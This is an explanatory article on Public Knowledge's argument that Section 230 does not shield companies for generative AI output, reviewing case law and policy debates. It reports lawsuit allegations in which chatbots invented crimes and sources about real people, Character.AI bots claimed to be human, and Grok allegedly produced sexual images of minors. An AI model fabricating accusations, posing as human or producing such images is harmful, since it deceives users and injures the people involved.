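# Public Knowledge on Section 230 and liability for generative AI outputs

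## What Section 230 protects, and how Public Knowledge has defended it

Section 230 is a 1996 United States law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. If someone defames a neighbor in a YouTube comment, the neighbor can sue the commenter but, in most cases, not YouTube. Congress wrote the law with message boards in mind. It is harder to apply to generative AI models, which produce text, images and other material in response to a prompt, because the harmful words come from the company's own software and it is not obvious that anyone else wrote them.

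Public Knowledge, a non-profit consumer advocacy group in Washington, holds that Section 230 does not and should not cover the output of generative AI models. The group has defended Section 230 for years, including at the Supreme Court, and its view on AI applies the reading it defended there. Bergmayer, Petros and Feld (2023), in *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*, describe it as a non-partisan organization that promotes free expression, an open internet and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. Macpherson and Wilsmann (2025) write in *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* that free expression has been its "bedrock" since its founding more than 20 years ago.

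### The text of the law

Congress passed Section 230 largely to undo a 1995 decision against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York state court had treated Prodigy as the publisher of a libelous message on one of its financial boards, and so responsible for it, because Prodigy had deleted other messages for offensiveness and bad taste. Prodigy received over 60,000 messages a day and said it could not review them all. In 1991 a federal court in New York had compared CompuServe, a rival service, to a bookstore or newsstand, which is liable for unlawful material only if it knows or has reason to know what the material contains. Together, the rulings made it safer for a service to moderate nothing than to delete some messages and risk liability for the rest. Congress wanted to spare services "this grim choice," Kozinski (2008) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that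 covers California, in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*.

The core of Section 230 is one sentence in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars treating a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." A defendant must meet three conditions to receive this protection.

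The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which is usually easy to show. The definition covers any service or system that gives multiple users access to a server, including those that libraries and schools run. It also covers makers of software that can filter, organize, translate, or "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." Individual users get the same protection as companies. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), which Bergmayer and colleagues cite, the law protected Twitter users who had retweeted a post, though it would not have protected their own comments.

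The lawsuit must also treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), for example, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the duty the defendant allegedly violated came from its role as a publisher. If so, the plaintiff could not save the claim by calling it negligence instead of defamation.

The information must also come from someone else, and the argument about AI depends on this condition. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A service can therefore lose its protection by helping to create or develop the material, even if a user also contributed, because two parties can both be providers of the same item. For this reason, courts apply the test to each piece of content and not to the company as a whole. A 2019 explainer by Public Knowledge gives the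 example of the Wall Street Journal, which can be liable for one of its own articles but not for the comments underneath.

A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

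### Recommending a video as publishing it

Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in Paris in 2015, including an American college student. The student's family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Anti-Terrorism Act, alleging that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to people whose characteristics suggested an interest in them. Section 230 seemed to bar the claim, but the family argued that they were suing over the recommendations, not the publication of the videos. The US government partly agreed, arguing that YouTube communicates a message of its own through its algorithms.

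Public Knowledge took Google's side when *Gonzalez v. Google* reached the Supreme Court. Bergmayer and colleagues start from the common law of defamation, where publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than the one it defames. Showing old material to a new audience counts as publishing it again. YouTube hosts the videos and shows viewers the recommended ones, which they can watch immediately. So a YouTube recommendation is a publication even in the narrow, technical sense, however many people it reaches.

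Public Knowledge acknowledges a gap in this argument. A film review recommends a film without publishing it, and courts have held that linking to an article does not republish it. For such cases, the group relies on a broader test, under which Section 230 bars any claim where liability depends on the objectionable content of third-party material. It supports the test with a clause that forbids inconsistent lawsuits under state and local law. The family in *Gonzalez v. Google* sued under a federal statute, so that clause supports the test only indirectly, and the argument depends mainly on the law's core sentence. The test is still plausible because, as the group's legal director, John Bergmayer, told Lennett (2023), nobody in that case would have anything to sue about if the recommended video were harmless.

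On this reading, it doesn't matter that software does the choosing. An algorithm is a sequence of steps, and "display the most recent content first" is an algorithm. Bergmayer and colleagues see YouTube's far more complicated algorithm as different only in degree. A website that puts posts under the heading "Today's Most Important Posts" is recommending them, and it is still recommending them if it picks the posts to suit each visitor. Search engines also rank and personalize what they show, so a rule that exposed recommendations to lawsuits would be hard to write without also covering search results. They conclude that there is no line between organizing content and recommending it.

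They also argue that recommending a video does not make YouTube its co-author. If "development" included the steps a service takes to bring a finished video to new viewers, the statute would protect nothing, since every service takes such steps. The government agreed with them on this point. A service that writes its own blurbs for a list of recommended videos is responsible for the blurbs, but the videos are still someone else's content.

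### Where publishing stops

The same reading limits the law. When Public Knowledge filed the brief, it summarized the rule as "publishing, but only publishing." Section 230 does not protect the other things that internet companies do, even when those things make the publishing profitable. An online marketplace that takes payment, offers buyer protection and handles shipping may count as a seller, and a seller's liability for a defective product depends on the defect, regardless of who wrote the listing. One decision that Bergmayer and colleagues cite for this, *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, is weak support because the full appeals court vacated it to rehear the case. The city of Santa Monica could hold rental sites liable for booking unlicensed homes because the sites could keep publishing the listings unchanged. Collecting personal data is not publishing either, even if a company uses the data solely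 to decide which posts to show to whom.

Creating content also falls outside the shield, and here the boundary is harder to find. Bergmayer and colleagues mark it with three cases.

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. To join, subscribers had to choose from menus of answers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their preferences on the same points. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. Kozinski held that Section 230 did not protect the site for the questions, which it had written, or for the profile pages it built from the answers, each of which was "a collaborative effort" between the site and the subscriber. The site kept its protection for an open comments box, where some of what subscribers wrote was plainly discriminatory. The test was whether the site had contributed materially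 to the alleged illegality. Under that test, an editor can correct the spelling in a user's post and stay protected, but loses protection by deleting the word "not" from a sentence saying that a named person did not steal some artwork.

Bergmayer and colleagues cite the case for the principle that a service is responsible for what it helps to create. They overstate the result when they write that the site was liable. The court only denied it immunity and sent the case back for a decision on whether it had broken housing law. Their reading of "develop" as "create" also conflicts with Kozinski's reasoning. He criticized a dissenting colleague for a definition with much the same effect, because the statute lists creation and development separately and each word must mean something. The two readings probably give the same result for YouTube's recommendations, but Kozinski's leaves more room to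 hold a service responsible for content that it shaped without writing.

*Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit decision, concerns how much a service may alter someone's content before it becomes the service's own. The editor of an email newsletter received a message falsely alleging that some artwork was stolen. He edited it lightly, added a short headnote and sent it to his subscribers, and the owner of the art sued him for libel. The court said that publishers may choose and edit material "while retaining its basic form and message," as quoted in the case digest Internet Library. Bergmayer and colleagues infer that a provider that changes the fundamental character of someone's material has created new content of its own. This is a reasonable inference, but the court did not have to decide the point because the editor's changes were small. The editor did not win outright, because the court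 sent the case back to establish whether the tipster had offered the message for posting. If the email was private, the decision to put it online was the editor's own.

*Brooks v. Thomson Reuters* applies the limit to a company that assembles its product from other people's data. Thomson Reuters sells access to CLEAR, a database of personal dossiers that draw on social media posts, motor vehicle records, arrest records, license plate sightings and data brokers' files. Two civil rights activists in California sued over the sale of their information. One said his file recorded a divorce and unpaid child support, when he had never legally married and had no children at the time. Thomson Reuters argued that Section 230 protected it because the data came from third parties. Chen (2021), in *Brooks et al v. Thomson Reuters Corporation*, rejected the argument because no user had posted the dossiers.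 The company "generates all the dossiers" and was therefore their content provider.

This is one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge must accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It is also a slightly awkward precedent for Public Knowledge, because Chen observed elsewhere in the order that Thomson Reuters "does not transform this information in any way." That suggests compiling the information was enough to make the company responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that organizing other people's content is only publishing. Bergmayer and colleagues reconcile the two by saying that Section 230 covers "actual expressive material" from third parties but does not let a company repackage their data, facts and claims as its own expression. The statute, however, uses the word "information" without that qualifier. Chen's own reason, that nobody had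 given Thomson Reuters a finished dossier to post, seems stronger.

Their simplest example is a YouTube user who picks up a defamatory claim somewhere and repeats it in a video in his own words. Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so he might argue that another person first "provided" the information. The argument fails because the statement is his, even if the claim started with someone else. Public Knowledge applies this reasoning to generative AI.

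The Supreme Court decided none of these questions. In May 2023 it resolved *Gonzalez* in a three-page unsigned opinion. *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports that the family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case that the plaintiffs lost the same day. The Court vacated the lower ruling, sent the case back and declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint with "little, if any, plausible claim for relief," as ABA Journal quotes it. The Court therefore neither endorsed nor rejected Public Knowledge's reading. At the time, by Bergmayer's account to Lennett, every appeals court that had addressed the issue agreed with that reading.

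### Why the group defends the law

Public Knowledge's reasons for keeping Section 230 are mostly practical. Bergmayer told Lennett that if services were liable for every post, online speech would become "very tame and lawyer-approved," or platforms would give up moderating and turn into wastelands. The group cares about the second danger, which is the Prodigy problem, because it considers moderation compatible with free speech. Macpherson and Wilsmann argue that harassment and hate speech silence people, especially those society already marginalizes, so free expression for everyone requires some moderation.

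Public Knowledge also defends Section 230 as a protection for competition. A lawsuit costs money even when it fails, and Google can afford many more of them than a newcomer can. Bergmayer and colleagues give the example of Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, each with its own rules. One person may run a server that carries thousands of posts a day, and could not take on a publisher's liability for all of them. Bergmayer and colleagues accept that Section 230 may have helped today's giants grow, but they blame the giants' continued dominance on weak antitrust enforcement, economies of scale and network effects. They expect that weakening Section 230 would mainly hurt challengers.

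After the *Gonzalez* ruling, Public Knowledge argued that plaintiffs suing over moderation decisions would lose even without Section 230, because the First Amendment fully protects those decisions, though the cases would take longer and cost more. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview from Congress's research service, are more cautious and expect the First Amendment to protect services less than Section 230 does now. Both views can be right if the weaker protection applies to hosting posts rather than moderating them. A service that removes a post is exercising its own editorial judgment, but one that leaves up a libel may have no constitutional defense.

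Public Knowledge's 2019 explainer calls it "hyperbolic" to say that the internet could not have developed without Section 230, since courts might have worked out a sensible standard on their own. The group objects to repeal now because thin case law from the early 1990s would again govern, and would apply to an industry the courts never contemplated.

Public Knowledge's *How to Protect Free Expression Online* (2021) sets out nine principles for anyone who wants to amend the law. Platforms should tell users in plain language what the rules are, why a post came down and how to appeal, and they must stay free to protect marginalized users from harassment. Congress should confine reforms to larger platforms or accommodate small ones. It could require platforms to interoperate, so that people who dislike one platform's choices can leave for another. Reforms should target conduct rather than content,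 partly because content-neutral rules stand a better chance under the First Amendment.

Two of the principles restate the distinction between publishing and other business. Section 230 does not shield Amazon when it stocks and ships a defective product, and it should not shield content that a platform has taken money to publish. Excluding paid content would require new legislation, and the group has since proposed amendments on advertising and product design. Under the ninth principle, lawmakers who want to remove the shield should first establish that doing so would address the harm they have in mind, and they should not treat Section 230 as a reward for platforms' good behavior in other areas.

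## Whether a model's output is the company's own content

Public Knowledge's 2023 blog post *Sorry Sydney* compares AI companies to a YouTube user who retells a libel in his own words. A 2025 post on reforming Section 230 briefly restates the argument. The two posts rely on four premises: a model turns its training material into new information, AI is a tool and not a third-party user, companies' filters further shape the output, and a company that is even partly responsible for content loses Section 230 protection for it.

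### The four premises

Most of the argument depends on the claim about training material. A large language model learns from a huge body of text to predict a plausible next word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, contrasts this with a search engine, which retrieves and displays a passage from somebody's website. Public Knowledge finds it "disingenuous" to call a model a mere publisher of the texts it learned from: "You don't need millions of dollars worth of GPUs for that." But the group concedes that Section 230 does not require a service to present third-party content in full or verbatim. So not every change of wording can count as new content, and the group does not say how much change is enough.

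If AI is a tool, a company can't disown a chatbot's output by treating the chatbot as "another information content provider." *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes law professor Eugene Volokh's 2023 warning that immunity for a chatbot's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." But calling AI a tool doesn't show that the company is the author, since a word processor is also a tool and what people type in it is theirs. The author could still be the user or the people who wrote the training texts.

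Public Knowledge allows that the people who wrote the training texts, the company and maybe the user are all co-creators of an output. The company would still lose protection, because Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. This reasoning is correct but incomplete, since under the *Roommates.com* test only a material contribution to the illegality counts. The group's conclusion therefore holds only where the unlawful element came from the model.

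It is also unclear which company the argument applies to. In 2023 the group wrote about companies that deploy models, and in 2025 about developers, which are often different firms. A shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website could argue that the developer is the "other" provider, and Public Knowledge's premises imply that the developer is a content provider. Neither post addresses this.

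The premise about filters is the weakest, and the group's argument would be stronger without it. AI companies often block or alter outputs that would break their rules, and Public Knowledge reasons that this is "further shaping" what users see. But a social network that deletes harassment also shapes what users see, and Public Knowledge has long argued that this does not make the network the author of the posts that remain. In the same 2025 post, it praises Section 230 for encouraging platforms to moderate. Applied consistently, the premise would bring back the Prodigy problem, because a company that filtered its chatbot would be easier to sue than one that didn't.

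Some courts do use a test of this kind. Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* includes two 2025 rulings, from Texas and California, under which a defendant loses protection if it contributes to or "shapes" the content. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the idea nonsensical. Public Knowledge could cite these rulings against AI companies, but the same test would also threaten the platforms it defends.

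Part of the premise is defensible. Blocking a finished answer is moderation, while training a model to write different sentences is closer to writing them. But then the company is responsible because its model produced the sentences, which repeats the first premise.

### From a user's post to an invented crime

If a user posts on a social network that a named dentist is a thief, Section 230 protects the network because the words are the user's. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a website did not lose this protection by moderating with generative AI, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

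When a search engine shows a snippet of a user's post, the words are still the user's, even though software selected them. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, protected Google's snippets in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* because they derived entirely from the pages they described. In *Obado v. Magedson*, another court protected autocomplete, the search terms that an engine suggests as someone types. Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, relied on both cases in her 2023 Techdirt essay, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She treats ChatGPT's answers as a more elaborate kind of snippet, composed entirely of third-party information from the web.

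The comparison to search snippets is not very good, because a reader can find a snippet's words on the page it came from but usually can't find a chatbot's sentence in any source. Autocomplete is a closer precedent, since it also predicts text, but the court protected it because other websites and users had already connected the plaintiff's name with the suggested terms. Miers herself told a commenter under the essay that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest."

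AI summaries of search results are harder to classify because they draw on particular pages that a reader can check. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two local publishers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had tied the publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the AI had confused them with other, disreputable companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, as Techdirt reports. The judges held that the overview was Google's own content, calling it "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content," in Connor's translation for the broadcaster DW. The order was a temporary injunction under German law, and Google said it would appeal.

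An American court could reach the same result under Section 230. Even if every page the software drew on were accurate, Google would still be the only source of the accusation against the publishers. A piece in Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, similarly said that the remixing argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it.

Public Knowledge seems to disagree with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also defends Section 230, about cases where one of the pages did contain the false accusation and the summary reworded it. EFF's February 2026 paper, *Generative AI and Section 230*, would protect the company if its tool "simply aggregates existing information, as a search engine does," even when the output is defamatory. EFF considers the company unprotected if the tool fabricates harmful content.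 Between these it sees a gray area, where the output blends the user's input with the AI's and courts should decide case by case.

EFF would protect aggregation because the content was already online, but that reasoning would also excuse a YouTube user who retells a libel. The *Roommates.com* test better supports EFF's conclusion, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the source's falsehood and adds none. Public Knowledge can answer that someone other than the page's author created the new sentence. It says that Section 230 is not an "I read it on the internet so don't blame me!" statute. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them would govern every AI product that searches the web and reports what it finds.

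An invented accusation is much easier to classify. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg, and had stalked an ex-wife who does not exist. To decide whether to dismiss the suit, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted as true Starbuck's allegations that the tools had made these statements and invented their sources. If so, Google could not have been publishing a third party's information, and Public Knowledge and EFF would both deny it Section 230 protection.

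In the opposite case, the user dictates the content, for example by telling the model to write that his landlord burned down the building. Public Knowledge's premises are about what it calls "normal" outputs, and it adds that its view "may be different" if a user directly prompts specific content. EFF likewise treats harmful content that the user generated as protected. A defamation claim against the company would probably fail anyway, because Adams lists publication to a third party among the elements of defamation, and only the user has seen the sentence. If he posts it, he is the one publishing it.

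Public Knowledge does not say how direct or specific the prompt must be, and many prompts fall between a plain question and dictation. Suppose a user asks for a news story about the landlord's arson, and the model invents a witness and an insurance policy. The user supplied only the accusation. The sensible approach is to ask who supplied the part that makes the text unlawful, as the court did in *Roommates.com*.

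The exception for direct prompts looks riskier when it applies to images. In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test how far Section 230 goes. Whoever uploaded the photos presumably asked for such images, so a broad exception would help xAI. A narrow one would not, because Grok made the images, even though the user supplied the photos and the request. Public Knowledge needs the narrow version to keep the exception from covering some of the worst material these models produce.

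### Whether the prompt makes the user the author

In 2023, Miers thought the best argument for Section 230 protection was that ChatGPT wrote only in response to users' prompts. The service did not encourage unlawful requests, and OpenAI's guardrails made it refuse many of them. She therefore saw it as similar to the open comments box on Roommates.com, for which the site kept its protection.

Unlike the comments box, which displayed what the subscriber had typed, a chatbot displays text that the user did not type and often could not have predicted. Someone who sends a question to a newspaper's advice columnist causes the column to exist but doesn't write it. The argument works for the landlord sentence but fails for Starbuck's imaginary ex-wife, because a person who asks about Starbuck has not supplied any accusation.

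Miers, formerly one of the more prominent defenders of Section 230 protection for chatbots, has since changed her position and now largely agrees with Public Knowledge about the current statute. Brown quotes her in 2026 as saying that AI providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots produce, which puts them outside Section 230. Her reason is that the output expresses the developer's "own editorial framing." This argument shares some of the weakness of the filter premise, because a platform's moderation also expresses editorial judgment and the platform keeps its protection. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards, and she expects AI to need a new, tailored immunity at some point.

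Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with Senator Ron Wyden, told the Washington Post in 2023 that if someone challenges content ChatGPT has created as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Public Knowledge reports that Wyden holds the same view. But courts interpret the text that Congress passed, and what two members said about it 27 years later is weak evidence of its meaning. Cox's version of the rule is also stricter than the one courts apply, because under his, any contribution to the content ends the protection.

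According to GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez* that Section 230 would not protect AI chatbots. The case did not involve a chatbot, and remarks at oral argument are not binding.

### What the courts have decided

The rulings closest to this question concern advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, sued Meta over Facebook ads that used his name and likeness to promote cryptocurrency scams. A California state court dismissed the case in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. After Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, where Judge P. Casey Pitts let part of it go ahead in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, Forrest alleged that Meta's tools "mix and match" the images, text and audio that advertisers supply, and use generative AI to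 optimize the result. At that stage, it was enough that the AI might have made the ads more effective, even if it had not written the lies. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, called the opinion "surprising and troubling."

In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the same federal court decided *Bouck v. Meta*, which involved a stronger allegation. Ads on Facebook and Instagram had drawn investors into a pump-and-dump scheme, in which organizers talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images around an advertiser's message. A scammer who entered a message promising astronomical weekly returns would get back a batch of ads containing his language and much more. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that everything offensive came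 from the scammers. Seeborg wrote that Section 230 lets a service "structure the information provided by users" but not create it (excerpted in Tushnet, 2026). He accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

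That is almost exactly Public Knowledge's argument, and it also counters the one Miers made in 2023. On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a suit by financial professionals whom similar ads had falsely shown endorsing stocks. They blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the ads, not its AI for writing them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had created the fraud and the targeting tools were neutral, though he let the plaintiffs amend it. Together, the rulings match Public Knowledge's position that Section 230 protects recommending content but not generating it.

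These two rulings are still weak support. One trial judge made both on motions to dismiss, and he treated the extent of Meta's contribution as a disputed question of fact. *Bouck* then failed in June 2026 for a reason unrelated to Section 230. A 1998 federal law bars state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities, and the investors' claim fell under that law because they argued that Meta had made the false statements. Another judge used the same reasoning in July to reject two similar suits. No court has therefore examined the text Advantage+ Creative generated.

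Appeals courts have not settled whether a model's output is the company's own content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. If a company can lose the law's protection by recommending someone else's video, it can surely lose it by writing a new answer. Public Knowledge can hardly welcome this argument for its conclusion, because it contradicts the position the group took in *Gonzalez*. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's Mike Masnick regards early dismissal of bad cases as the law's main benefit. If he is right, the ruling reduces what an AI company could gain in that circuit by persuading a court that its model's output is not its own content.

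No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called the use of the defense for generative AI products an issue of first impression. Courts have so far resolved the chatbot cases on other grounds. According to a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) because ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable person would have taken the output for fact, and because the company's efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. In *Starbuck*, Google argued unsuccessfully that the plaintiff had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages, and the opinion does not mention Section 230.

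In another suit against Google, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says customers canceled contracts after Google's AI gave them the false information that the state attorney general had sued the contractor, according to PPC Land. By January 2026, the case had only got as far as a ruling that Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

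The chatbot company Character.AI also had not invoked Section 230 in a suit against it, and someone Fortune (2025) interviewed took this as a sign that AI companies know the defense would probably fail. That may be true, but they may also prefer to win on easier grounds rather than risk a precedent that would bind them in every later case. Google could still raise the defense in *Starbuck*.

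## Whether AI companies should have a shield, and who should bear the cost of harm

Whatever the courts decide about current law, Congress could extend Section 230 to AI companies or create a new shield for them. Public Knowledge opposes both. In *Sorry Sydney*, it argues that without comprehensive AI regulation, tort law is one of the few checks on reckless companies and dangerous products. Tort law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, whereas a shield would leave the injured person or society at large to pay while the company kept the profits from a "barely tested technology." The group would rather keep AI companies under the rule that already applies to most businesses, a general duty of care and liability for harm.

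In its 2025 post, the group adds that the new administration favored speed over safety, which made the courts "a necessary check" until a governance framework exists. So the argument depends partly on what regulators do. California now requires companion chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols and to suggest a break to children every three hours, but those rules don't help someone whom a chatbot libels. Tort law is also an incomplete check. It works only after someone is hurt, and it rarely reaches harms spread thinly over many people, because no individual claim is worth bringing.

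### Perault's temporary immunity

In *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, Matt Perault (2023), who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, agrees with Public Knowledge about the current law but wants Congress to change it. He predicted that companies that could face a long lawsuit over any prompt would deploy their models narrowly. They might admit only vetted users, suppress legitimate speech along with illegal speech, or leave some states. Start-ups, unlike Google and Microsoft, could not afford the lawyers.

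He considered two edits to Section 230 and saw problems with each. Deleting "in part" from the definition of a content provider would protect AI companies but also widen the protection of every other platform. Exempting language models whenever they answer a query would give their makers too little reason to prevent illegal output. He leaned toward a separate law with a narrow immunity that would expire after two years and exclude cases such as active involvement in federal crimes. Companies would share data with researchers, and government-funded committees would study the effects and recommend permanent rules.

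Public Knowledge accepts some of these predictions and welcomes one of them, that companies will deploy models only where they can bear the costs. It also agrees that large companies can better afford lawsuits, but says this is true of most torts. A national restaurant chain can defend a food-poisoning case more easily than a small restaurant can, but Public Knowledge argues that the answer is not to make it "easier for small businesses to poison people."

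The analogy is convincing for claims that deserve to succeed, but less so for weak claims, which also cost money to defend against and which worried Perault too. A bigger problem with his proposed two-year immunity is that people hurt during that period would bear their own losses. If Congress had passed it in early 2023, it might have barred a suit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in February 2024 after using chatbots on Character.AI for ten months.

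Public Knowledge offers to revisit the question of a shield if the benefits of language models become apparent and frivolous lawsuits seem to be holding them back. A 2023 piece from the group described ChatGPT as "mostly" a fun toy. By late 2025 the group wrote that it would be hard to find a 16-year-old who hadn't used ChatGPT for homework, search or advice. The first condition is therefore much closer to being met. The second is not, because the lawsuits now pending against OpenAI mostly concern deaths and serious harm and have not visibly slowed the company.

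R Street's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* predicts much worse damage than Perault does. R Street, a free-market think tank, was opposing a Senate bill that would exclude generative AI from Section 230. It imagines a user who gets ChatGPT to invent a reason why the actor Tony Danza hates puppies, then cuts out the disclaimers and turns the rest into a libel. R Street says OpenAI would be liable for content the user forced it to assemble, and that AI companies "could not operate at all" because people will always find ways around their rules. But the user in this example made the libel by removing the disclaimers, and a court could hold the user responsible even if OpenAI had no shield.

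R Street also credits Section 230 with much of the growth of the US digital economy, which produced $3.7 trillion of gross output in 2021, and warns that China and the United Arab Emirates are catching up in open models. The output figure measures the size of the industry, not what the law contributed to it. The legal question is still open, and companies have since kept building products knowing they might not have the protection. That is a better test, and it makes "decimated" look like a poor forecast. It doesn't prove that liability is harmless, because nobody can count the products that companies decided not to release.

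### Small platforms and small AI firms

The competition argument is awkward for Public Knowledge because the group defends Section 230 partly to protect small services, such as one-person Mastodon servers. Yet in a 2025 post, it argued that litigation costs alone are unlikely to decide whether AI firms enter the market. It said the massive investments those firms already need in training data, energy and computing power, "even for open models," are larger barriers.

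This argument about cost is incomplete, because a start-up that has spent its money on computing has less left for lawyers. Control is a better reason to treat AI companies differently from Mastodon hosts. A Mastodon host carries other people's posts and can't read them all, and its easiest way to avoid liability is to delete lawful posts or close. An AI company can't read every output either, but it chose the training data, and it can test the model before release and retrain it when something goes wrong. Liability gives the company a reason to use that control. It may also make the model refuse too much, as Perault fears, but the company can at least improve its product.

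The difference holds for companies that train large models, but not for people who start with an open model, which anyone can download and adapt. Public Knowledge is right that training an open model is expensive, but using one can be cheap because somebody else has already paid for the training. A small team could easily spend more on one lawsuit than on everything else it does.

Public Knowledge came close to conceding this later in 2025. Its *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* calls an occasional lawsuit a "mere nuisance" for OpenAI, then worth $500 billion. As in the Mastodon argument, it says small open-source teams lack the "financial cushion to absorb judgments or litigation costs."

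### What a plaintiff must still prove

Without Section 230, a company has one fewer defense. The plaintiff must still prove the whole claim, and the company can still contest duty, injury and causation, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out.

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how demanding this can be. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the answer falsely described Mark Walters, a gun-rights radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made things up and worked out within 90 minutes that it had done so here, so the output did not communicate a fact to him. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He also conceded that he suffered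 no actual damages.

Cason rejected the theory that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. If it were, she wrote, a developer could not run one at all, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors." This largely answers R Street's argument, because under ordinary defamation law a careful company can already make mistakes without being liable.

The ruling may make it too easy for AI companies to avoid liability. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, observes that defamation suits over chatbots are pointless if warnings are always enough. In that case, the check that Public Knowledge relies on would be weak for libel. Goldman also sees a risk for smaller firms. The court credited OpenAI with meeting industry standards, but OpenAI more or less sets those standards, and a company with less money might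 not meet them. Walters had an unusually weak case, though. Wolf River Electric, which says it lost contracts over a false statement by Google's AI, would have a much stronger claim to damages.

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, relied mainly on product liability. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots were designed to seem human, that many insisted they were real people, and that her son became addicted to them. The company replied that its app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected the output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product only for claims arising from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as Law360's *Google,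 Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order. That distinction would make it hard to bring a libel claim as a product claim.

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. To win on her remaining claims, Garcia would have had to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her son's death. Before she could, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her case and several others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The settlement compensates a family but leaves no ruling on whether the design was defective.

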